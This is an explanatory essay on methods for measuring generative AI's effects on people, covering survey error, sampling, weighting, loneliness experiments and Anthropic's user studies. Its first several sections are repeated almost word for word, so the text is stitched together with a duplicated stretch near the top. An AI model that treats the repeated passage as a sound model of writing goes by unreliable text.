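# Measuring the effects of generative AI on people and societies: samples, surveys, preferences and research with human subjects

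## What it takes to measure an effect on a society

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are its best-known form. Researchers who study its effects on people's work, learning, friendships or politics mostly use standard social science methods: surveys, experiments, interviews and records of behaviour. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) observed in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that evaluating AI's impact on people involves the known difficulties of sampling, surveying, determining preferences and working with human subjects, and that the scale at which companies build and release AI creates further difficulties.

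The observation comes from a framework that grew out of workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. Solaiman and colleagues republished it in December 2025 as a chapter of an Oxford handbook on generative AI. The framework divides evaluation into two parts. The first covers the "base system", a model and its components before anyone has settled on a use for them, and has seven categories: stereotyped output, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the working conditions of the people who label and moderate data. The second covers people and society and has five categories: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystems and the environment.

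Solaiman and colleagues define social impact as an effect on people and society over any span of time, but they concentrate on harmful, measurable effects. That is a reasonable start for a safety framework, but it isn't enough. A researcher who looks only for harm won't record benefits, and for many questions about chatbots nobody knows in advance whether the effect will be harmful or beneficial.

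### Testing a model and measuring people

Most evaluation still happens in the base-system half of the framework. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the framework to review 186 reports that developers published with their model releases and 248 later sources. They excluded the people-and-society half because its effects depend on how someone deploys a model. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorted safety tests into three layers (what a model can do, what happens when a person uses it, and what happens to the systems around them) and found few tests beyond the first. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), capability benchmarks were still the dominant standard as of October 2026.

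People using a language model can do much worse at a task than the model does alone, as an experiment with medical advice shows. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Language models given the full text of a scenario named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who were randomly assigned to use either one of the same models or whatever help they would normally use, mostly an internet search. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The other group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

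The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Many participants who did receive a correct suggestion did not include it in their final answer. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with exam-style medical questions and simulated patients, but neither predicted the results well. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so I would not assume the gap is the same size for current systems.

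## What it takes to measure an effect on a society

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are its best-known form. Researchers who study its effects on people's work, learning, friendships or politics mostly use the standard methods of social science: surveys, experiments, interviews and records of behaviour. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) observed that evaluating AI's impact on people involves the known difficulties of sampling, surveying, determining preferences and working with human subjects, and that the scale on which companies build and release AI creates further difficulties.

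The observation comes from a framework that grew out of workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. Solaiman and colleagues republished it in December 2025 as a chapter of an Oxford handbook on generative AI. The framework divides evaluation into two parts. The first covers the "base system", which is a model and its components before anyone has decided how to use them. Its seven categories are stereotyped output, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the working conditions of the people who label and moderate data. The second part covers people and society, and its five categories are trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystems and the environment.

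Solaiman and colleagues define social impact as an effect on people and society over any span of time, but they concentrate on harmful, measurable effects. This is a reasonable starting point for a safety framework, but it is too narrow on its own. A researcher who looks only for harm won't record benefits, and for many questions about chatbots, nobody knows in advance whether the effect will be harmful or beneficial.

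### Testing a model and measuring people

Most evaluation still happens in the base-system half. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used the framework to review 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, along with 248 later sources. It left out the people-and-society half because those effects depend on how someone deploys a model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) had already sorted safety tests into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when a person uses it, and what happens to the systems around them. It found few tests beyond the capability layer. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), capability benchmarks were still the dominant standard by October 2026.

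In an experiment on medical advice, people using language models did much worse than the models did alone. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, who were randomly assigned to use either one of the same models or whatever help they would normally use, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the other group.

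The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Many participants who received a correct suggestion then left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues also tried exam-style medical questions and simulated patients, but neither predicted the human results well. A test of the model alone could not have detected the gap, though its size may not hold for current systems. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a missing symptom.

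Even this experiment covered only a short encounter, and some effects build up over months. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI in real use, gives the example of "AI psychosis" (a loose name for delusions and similar troubles in heavy chatbot users), which no single output causes. To study such effects, researchers have to follow people over time and decide what to compare them with.

### What exactly is the effect?

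The effect of chatbot use on a person's loneliness is the difference between how lonely they are after, say, three months with a chatbot, Y(1), and how lonely they would have been after the same three months without it, Y(0). Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so for someone who used the chatbot, Y(0) is missing. This missing outcome is called the *counterfactual*, and a study of effects needs a believable stand-in for it, usually the average loneliness of a similar group of people who did not use one.

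The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the researchers are trying to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that every quantitative study should state one, in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. An average effect over the N people in a population would be:

τ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

The hard part of applying the formula is defining what counts as use, what people do instead, how long it lasts and who the N people are. Those N people are the *target population*, everyone the researchers want to draw a conclusion about.

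Studies of loneliness have handled these points differently. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the researchers warn that holidays or the season might explain the fall. Because everyone had a chatbot, the study can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show how they differ from not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with a daily word game and found no significant difference in loneliness after three weeks. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that companion apps, which offer a simulated friend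 or partner, did relieve loneliness.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread).

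These findings are estimates of different things, so they shouldn't be counted as evidence for and against a single claim. A companion app may well comfort a lonely person for a while, and a general assistant may also, over a year or two, replace the small favours that the same person used to ask of colleagues and relatives.

### From a population to a recorded answer

Once researchers have an estimand, they still have to reach people and get usable answers from them. Survey methodologists describe what can go wrong under the name *total survey error*, which Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the central organising structure of their field. Error can enter at every step between the target population and the final dataset. Researchers start with a *sampling frame*, the list or channel from which they draw people in the target population. They pick a sample from the frame,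 some of the sample respond, and their answers go into the dataset.

The table follows an invented survey that asks how many chatbot users are lonely.

| Link in the chain | Share who are lonely | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Target population: all adult chatbot users | 30% | |
| Sampling frame: chatbot users in an online panel | 34% | Coverage error, +4 points |
| Sample: panel members who get an invitation | 33% | Sampling error, −1 point |
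| Respondents: those who answer | 36% | Nonresponse error, +3 points |
| Recorded answers: respondents who say that they are lonely | 31% | Measurement error, −5 points |

The total error is the sum, 4 − 1 + 3 − 5 = +1 point. The survey result is close to the truth only by luck, because lonely people were overrepresented among the respondents but some were too shy to say they were lonely, and these errors largely offset each other. The margin of error that newspapers print with a poll usually covers only sampling error, which is the smallest of the four errors here.

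A bigger sample reduces sampling error but may leave other errors unchanged. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* describes the standard example. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million Americans, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide. There was no sampling error, since the magazine wrote to everyone in its sampling frame. But people with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and leaned towards Landon, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot.

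Salganik separates *bias*, the error that would remain on average if someone ran the same survey a thousand times, from *variance*, the scatter of those thousand results. Researchers usually measure overall error by mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance. An unbiased survey whose results have a standard deviation of 5 points has a mean squared error of 25. A survey with a bias of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 has a mean squared error of 8, so it is the better survey despite its bias. Groves and Lyberg concede that most surveys never estimate the separate components of error, and they think the framework's lasting value is in the design stage, when a team decides where to spend its money.

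The last row of the table itself involves several steps. In *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, Pennay (2014) starts with the *construct*, the abstract thing that a measure should capture. Researchers turn the construct into a question, the respondent answers it, and someone codes and cleans the answers into a final dataset. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures its construct and not something else. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as the gap between the social connection that people want and the connection that they feel they have. Even an accurate count of the friends someone saw last week would therefore be a poor measure of loneliness.

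### The loneliness question in the chain

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a careful example of this chain. The title of their paper doesn't name a population. Their sampling frame was Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and they screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for a month or more, browse with Chrome, and agree to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers invited 1,250 people, of whom 625 entered the experiment and 500, about 6% of those screened, finished the last survey of the two weeks. The $40 condition probably matters most. Someone whose job depends on ChatGPT would refuse that offer, so we learn least from the result about the people who rely on AI most.

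Random assignment protects the comparison between the two groups from this kind of selection, but it doesn't widen the range of people the result applies to. Dropout after assignment is more worrying. Before the final survey, 43 of the 306 people in the two-week group left, as did 82 of the 319 in the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group $5.71. Zhao and colleagues corrected for the loss by assuming that the information they had recorded accounts for who left, and a second method of correction gave a similar answer. But the data can't show whether lonelier or more contented people left for reasons the surveys missed. If the loneliest people in the one-day group did, those who stayed would make the group look too contented, and the true benefit of giving up AI would be larger than the estimate. If the most contented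 people did, the true benefit would be smaller.

Both chatbot use and loneliness need careful measurement. The chatbot use in this study was mostly practical, and 84.4% of participants said that productivity was their most frequent purpose. The researchers' software blocked 36 AI services in the browser and could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants on a phone. They measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison group gave up AI for a single day partly to reduce this problem.

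The choice of questionnaire can change a study's findings. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant loss of connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The single question may pick up a passing mood that the broader scale is less sensitive to, in which case both could be valid measures of different constructs. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

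### What scale adds

None of this is peculiar to AI. Four further difficulties come from the size and speed of its spread:

- Companies often release a system in many countries at nearly the same time, so researchers can seldom compare a country that has it with a similar one that is still waiting.
- An untouched comparison group is hard to find. Zhao and colleagues note that the pool of non-users is shrinking, and those who remain still live and work among people who use AI.
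- The system can change in the middle of a study. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, who write about AI as a tool for running surveys, conclude that total survey error still applies but needs adapting to opaque systems and unpredictable updates.
- Effects too small to notice in one person can add up to a large total, as Weidinger and colleagues point out.

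Suppose, for example, that 100 million people use chatbots, their loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and 10% of them are above some threshold for severe loneliness. If chatbot use raises everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations, as much as two weeks of abstinence lowered scores in the experiment, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.9%, or about 1.9 million more people.

Detecting effects of this size also takes many participants. In a simple comparison of two groups, a study needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per group for a difference of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. They measured the same people several times, which adds some precision, but their reported p-value still implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01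 to 0.19. Among the 100 million imagined users, that range corresponds to between roughly 200,000 and 3.7 million more severely lonely people.

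## Who is in the sample

A company that runs a chatbot can recruit research participants very quickly. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviewed 80,508 of its users in one week of December 2025. But a large sample can still give inaccurate results, as the *Literary Digest* poll showed. Whether the interviews reflect the views of AI users in general depends mainly on who chose to take part.

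### Three ways to recruit people

For a *probability sample*, researchers pick people at random from a sampling frame, so that everyone in the frame has a known chance of selection above zero. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults from a panel of this kind in February for its June 2026 report on Americans and AI. It paid them between $5 and $15, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach, and interviewed some by telephone. However, as Pew Research Center explained in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), pollsters know only the chance that they select an address, not the chance that the person living there joins the panel and keeps answering.

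An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay, after seeing an advertisement or a rewards website. YouGov and Prolific run such panels. These companies can set quotas for age, sex or education, but they can't know how likely each person was to join the pool.

The third method is an invitation open to anyone who sees it. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a "national survey" whose target population was all Saudi nationals aged 13 and over, recruited participants by spreading a link through online and offline channels. The final sample included only 24 people who did not use generative AI. The paper rightly describes this as a convenience sample, and 24 people are far too few to represent the views of the country's non-users.

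*Self-selection*, where people decide whether to take part, affects all three methods because people can always decline. It is most damaging when people's reasons for taking part are linked to their answers. This is likely in AI research, since people who are comfortable online are easier to recruit online and more likely to use chatbots.

### What weighting can repair

Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. Suppose half the adults in a country are aged 18 to 29 and half are 65 or over. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) quotes Pew's finding that 66% of Americans aged 18 to 29 have used an AI chatbot, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. If those rates held in the imaginary country, 44.5% of its adults would have used one.

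A survey company recruits 1,000 people online from a population that is half young and half old. It gets 800 young people and 200 old ones, so its raw result is 57.4%. To correct this, it weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young people and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old people. The weighted result is 44.5%, which is the true figure for the population.

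The correction costs some precision, because much of the result now rests on 200 people. The usual formula for the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would give the same error, is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640

Careful pollsters base their margins of error on this smaller number, as the research institute Epoch AI (2026) does for a poll of 2,021 Americans about AI. Pew Research Center's margin of ±1.6 points for its 5,119 adults likewise corresponds to a simple random sample of about 3,750.

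Now suppose that old people who join online panels are keener on technology than other old people, and that 45% of those who join have used a chatbot. The raw result is 61.8% and the weighted result is 55.5%. Weighting brings the estimate closer to the true figure, but it is still 11 points too high. The effective sample size is still 640 and the margin of error is still about ±4 points, and researchers could not detect the problem from the data.

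Weighting by age works only if, within each age group, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of recruitment for a proposed survey panel in which people and AI systems would work together, shows how this can fail. Respondents who said they would probably join had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 against 3.13 on an attitude scale). They also leaned further to the right politically, and more of them were men. The two groups had similar levels of education, so weighting by education would have done almost nothing. These were only stated intentions, but the groups differed in the very attitude that an AI survey would be meant to measure.

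Researchers also have to weight a sample to match the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 AI users through Prolific. Weighting them to match all American adults would have made the sample less representative of AI users, who are younger and better educated than other adults. Zou, who works for the company Profound, instead multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by that group's estimated rate of AI use. He then weighted the sample to match the resulting profile of AI users. Weighting by age and education left an effective sample of about 1,800, and adding industry reduced it to about 1,300. These weights still assume that a 60-year-old AI user on Prolific resembles one who doesn't use Prolific.

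### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that remains when the people who answer differ from those who don't:

error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f)

The error is the sample average minus the population average, and f is the fraction of the population that answers. σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, which is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes/no question. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between whether a person answers and what their answer would be. It is positive if people who would say "yes" are more likely to take part.

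To derive the formula, let R be 1 for everyone who answers and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the answer each person gives or would give. The sample average is the population mean of R × G divided by f, the population mean of R. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation between R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It assumes nothing about how people came to be in the sample, but it does assume that their recorded answers are true.

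If Anthropic's 80,508 volunteers are treated as a sample of 1 billion AI users, f is about 0.00008 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 111. If ρ is 0.001 and the question splits people evenly, the error is 0.001 × 0.5 × 111 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Treating the volunteers as a random sample would give a margin of error of ±0.35 points.

Meng's effective sample size includes this bias, unlike the one based only on weights. It is approximately:

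n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

In the example, the 80,508 volunteers would be worth about 80 random respondents on this question. Even a correlation of 0.001 means that about 89 in every million people who would say "yes" take part, against 72 in every million who would say "no". People who would say "yes" are therefore 25% more likely to take part, which is quite believable for a question about whether AI has improved your life. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

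| ρ | Error | How much likelier "yes" people are to answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6 points | 2% | about 8,050 |
| 0.001 | 5.6 points | 25% | about 80 |
| 0.005 | 27.9 points | 3.5 times as likely | about 3 |
| 0.00897 | 50 points | Only "yes" people answer | 1 |

The last row shows the mathematical maximum for this question and this f. In a random sample of the same population, ρ would differ from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.00003.

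The maximum in the table also shows that ρ depends on f, so researchers can't carry a value from one study to another. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump in data on the 2016 American election. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 random ones. If voters were evenly split, Trump supporters would have been about a tenth less likely to answer than other voters, giving an error of 2.5 points. If we put 0.005 into the Claude example, the error rises to 28 points, because with such a small f the same correlation requires a much larger difference in how likely the two groups are to answer. If we instead keep that difference at about a tenth, the error stays at 2.5 points and ρ falls to about 0.0004. I find it easier to judge whether a bias is plausible by asking how much more likely one kind of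 person is to answer than by guessing at ρ.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. They also need the true population figure from another source, such as an election result.

### Surveys against vaccination records

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share by 17 percentage points in May 2021. Its effective sample size in April was below 10, meaning that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been about as accurate on average. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated the share by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos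 survey with about 1,000 responses was 4.2 points too high in mid-May, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Both large surveys sampled at random. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau drew from the about 81% of households on its address list for which it had an email address or mobile number. Most of the error must therefore have come from people missing from these lists, people who didn't reply, or untrue answers. Untrue answers are unlikely to be the main cause, since Axios and Ipsos also relied on what people said about themselves, although they worded the question differently.

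Better weighting would have helped the Facebook survey. Its weights ignored education and race, and even after weighting, its share of people without a college degree, who had lower vaccination rates, was nearly 20 points too low. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. Its respondents differed from the population in some way the weights didn't capture, and Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship as one possible difference.

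A biased survey can still get the trend right if the bias stays constant, but here the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 in May. A survey that tracks attitudes to AI could go wrong in the same way, for example if people who dislike AI became increasingly unwilling to answer questions about it.

Studies in other countries had similar results. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with official records and found a median error of 9.8 points. In 29 of them, the error was larger than chance could reasonably explain. Meng calls the underlying problem the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people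 more confident in a wrong answer.

### Opt-in panels against probability panels

*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* provides the most direct evidence on the two kinds of panel. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center put the same questions to 29,937 adults from three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples on the same 12 variables, including how often people use the internet, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

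The errors behind these averages varied a good deal from question to question. Pew Research Center found that the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked in the past week by 12. Both the opt-in and the probability samples were accurate on votes for each presidential candidate. The probability panels all overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who agree to answer surveys are also more likely to vote.

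Survey companies disagree about how to interpret such evidence, and their views tend to match what they sell. NORC, a research organisation with its own probability panel, argues in *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* that opt-in samples over-represent digitally connected people and that nobody can tell in advance when they will fail. Verasight, a survey company, replies that buyers can no longer judge whether data are accurate from the "probability" label. Pew's results support NORC on average, but the Census Bureau's survey supports Verasight, because it began with a random draw and was still badly wrong.

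None of Pew's benchmarks concerned AI, and no government record shows who is worried about it, so for AI questions researchers can usually only compare one survey with another. In February 2026, YouGov's *Technology Use* (2026), which used an opt-in panel, found that 14% of American adults used AI chatbots often, 22% sometimes and 27% rarely. In the same month, SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026), which used a probability panel, found that 52% had used a major AI platform in the past week. Here the opt-in panel does not appear to have exaggerated AI use.

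The SSRS figure is also hard to reconcile with Pew's, although both come from probability panels. People over 65 make up between a fifth and a quarter of American adults. Even if everyone from 30 to 64 had tried chatbots at the same rate as people under 30, Pew's age figures would imply that at most about 56% of adults had *ever* used one, so it would be surprising if 52% had used one in a single week. But the two organisations asked about different things, and some people may use the AI in a search engine or office program without thinking of it as a chatbot. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons how much of the disagreement comes from the panels.

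Opt-in sources can also differ from one another. The company EMI reports clear differences in ChatGPT use between panels, but it has a commercial reason to highlight them because it advises clients to blend several panels.

### Invitations that mention AI

Some opt-in samples are much less like the general public than YouGov's appears to be, and the wording of the invitation may be part of the reason. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) recruited 960 Americans on Prolific in August 2025. They used Prolific's tool to match the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey they cite.

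The study's title on Prolific was "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". Li and colleagues suspect that it attracted people who already knew and liked the subject, and they also note that Prolific members tend to know more about technology than other people. Their study can't separate these explanations because everyone saw the same title, but a future study could by randomly assigning people different titles. The researchers left any mention of failures or harms out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with bad experiences of AI, but this did nothing to keep out enthusiasts.

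The imbalance probably affected the findings. Most non-users in the study had a low opinion of generative AI, while users were overwhelmingly positive. Non-users were also more likely to mention how companies collect and use data, so a sample with few of them will make this concern look rarer than it is.

Weighting could bring the share of ChatGPT users down from 85% to 34%, but each non-user would have to count as much as about 11 users, and the effective sample size would fall from 960 to about 310. The 141 people who had not used ChatGPT would then represent two thirds of the country. They had all volunteered for a study with generative AI in its title, so they may not be typical non-users.

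The invitation can also ask for particular people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) called its Prolific study "Views of AI", asked for people with no background in computer science or AI, and removed those who turned out to have one. This keeps out specialists, but not other people who are especially interested in AI. Li and colleagues suggest not mentioning generative AI in the recruitment material.

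### Two studies by Anthropic

In late 2025, Anthropic carried out two very large studies of people's hopes and fears about AI. In the first, published as *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed the participants. The second is a survey called the Public Record. Anthropic (2026) published its first results in June.

| | Interviews | Public Record survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over |
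| Recruitment | Open invitation to everyone with a Claude.ai account | YouGov's opt-in panel, with quotas and weighting |
| Question about worries | An open question, after questions about hopes | A list of 20 possible harms to flag and rate |
| What counts as a worry | Claude sorts each interview into one or more categories | A rating of "somewhat worried" or higher |
| Most common worry | Unreliability, 26.7% | Job loss, 64% |
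| Worry about jobs | 22.3% (includes the wider economy) | 64% |

Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had found enough value in Claude to keep using it. It first reported that 67% of people worldwide viewed AI positively, then changed "people" to "interviewees" the next day. The correction matters because the sample excluded anyone who had never had an account and probably included few people who had tried Claude, disliked it and left.

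The Public Record includes non-users, and Anthropic gives a margin of error of ±0.6 points for its national results. A simple random sample of the same size, 51,993 people, would have a margin of ±0.43 points. The stated margin is wider because it allows for uneven weights, which reduce the effective sample size to about 27,000. Much of that reduction comes from YouGov's decision to aim for about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population. An answer from California therefore has to count for far more than one from a small state. This design makes states easier to compare but the national figures less precise.

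The stated margin assumes that, after weighting by state, age, gender, education and race, the people who answered are as worried as those who didn't. On a question that splits people evenly, the error would reach 0.6 points if worried people were just 2.4% more likely to join the panel and answer than similar people who are not worried. Anthropic also describes the survey as covering the internet population but weights it to all residents, so nobody in the sample represents people who are offline. If the survey is about as accurate as the opt-in samples in Pew's experiment, a typical error would be closer to 6 points.

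Even an error of 6 points is much too small to explain why 64% worried about jobs in one study and 22.3% in the other. Part of the gap comes from the difference in populations. Among the interviewees in North America, 24.6% worried about jobs and the economy, only slightly more than the share worldwide. In the Public Record, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. As a rough estimate, comparing North American Claude users with Americans who use AI at work every day narrows the gap from about 42 points to about 29. Some selection surely remains, since Claude users may differ from users of other chatbots, and people who accept an interview differ from people who ignore the invitation.

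The form of the questions probably explains much of the rest. The interviewer asked an open question about ways of developing AI that would go against the person's hopes or values, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. Survey respondents could select any number of harms from a list of 20, and even mild worry counted. Almost any harm on the list will therefore tend to get a higher percentage in the survey than in the interviews. Anthropic doesn't name unreliability among the harms in its survey results, and if it wasn't on the list, it couldn't have come first.

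Results also depend on how researchers sort the answers. Anthropic also searched the same interviews for any substantial discussion of certain benefits and harms, not just the answers to the question about concerns. By that count, 37% of interviewees raised unreliability and 18% raised economic displacement. Unreliability's lead grew from about 4 points to 19, with the same people in the sample.

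## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Anthropic's two studies got different answers about people's worries, which are hard to pin down. Survey results also differ on whether businesses use AI, which seems a simpler question. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, collected estimates of how many American businesses used AI in 2025, and they ranged from 9% to 78%. The samples explain some of this spread, but much of it comes from what each survey meant by "AI", "use" and "how many".

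### Four levels between an idea and a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) takes a social science framework that divides measurement into four levels and adapts it for people who evaluate AI systems. The framework fits surveys about AI equally well.

| Level | What it is | Example: "AI use" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | Asking ChatGPT for a recipe, running a warehouse robot, paying for a subscription, relying on a spam filter |
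| Systematised concept | One explicit definition | A business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces the data | The Census Bureau's question, its examples of AI, the answer options and the weights |
| Measurement | The result | 17% of American businesses in November 2025 |

The framework separates conceptual questions from operational ones. Whether a spam filter should count as AI use is a conceptual question, and a shop owner or a trade unionist may have a useful opinion on it. People who test questionnaires handle the operational questions, such as whether shop owners understand the phrase "natural language processing". Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

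Researchers then have to check the resulting measure, and Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence they can use. A measure has *face validity* if it looks reasonable, and *content validity* if it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. *Convergent validity* means it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. *Discriminant validity* means it differs from measures of other things, so a measure of AI use shouldn't simply track how many computers a firm owns. A measure with *hypothesis validity* reproduces what researchers already know, and one with *predictive validity* forecasts related events. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the numbers.

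The main American survey of business AI use predicts adoption reasonably well. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 9% of firms surveyed in early 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June. The survey's weakness was content validity, which is how fully the questions cover what they are meant to measure.

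### The Census Bureau rewrites its question

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and 10% to 15% of them reply. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". Firms that used AI for advertising or bookkeeping could now answer yes, and measured adoption rose at once from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out that there had been no sudden rush to adopt AI.

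The effect varied by industry, so adding seven points to all the old figures would not correct them. Allen's figures imply that the new wording raised the rate from about 5% to 12% among manufacturers and from about 23% to 33% among professional services firms, such as lawyers and consultants. Professional firms looked almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

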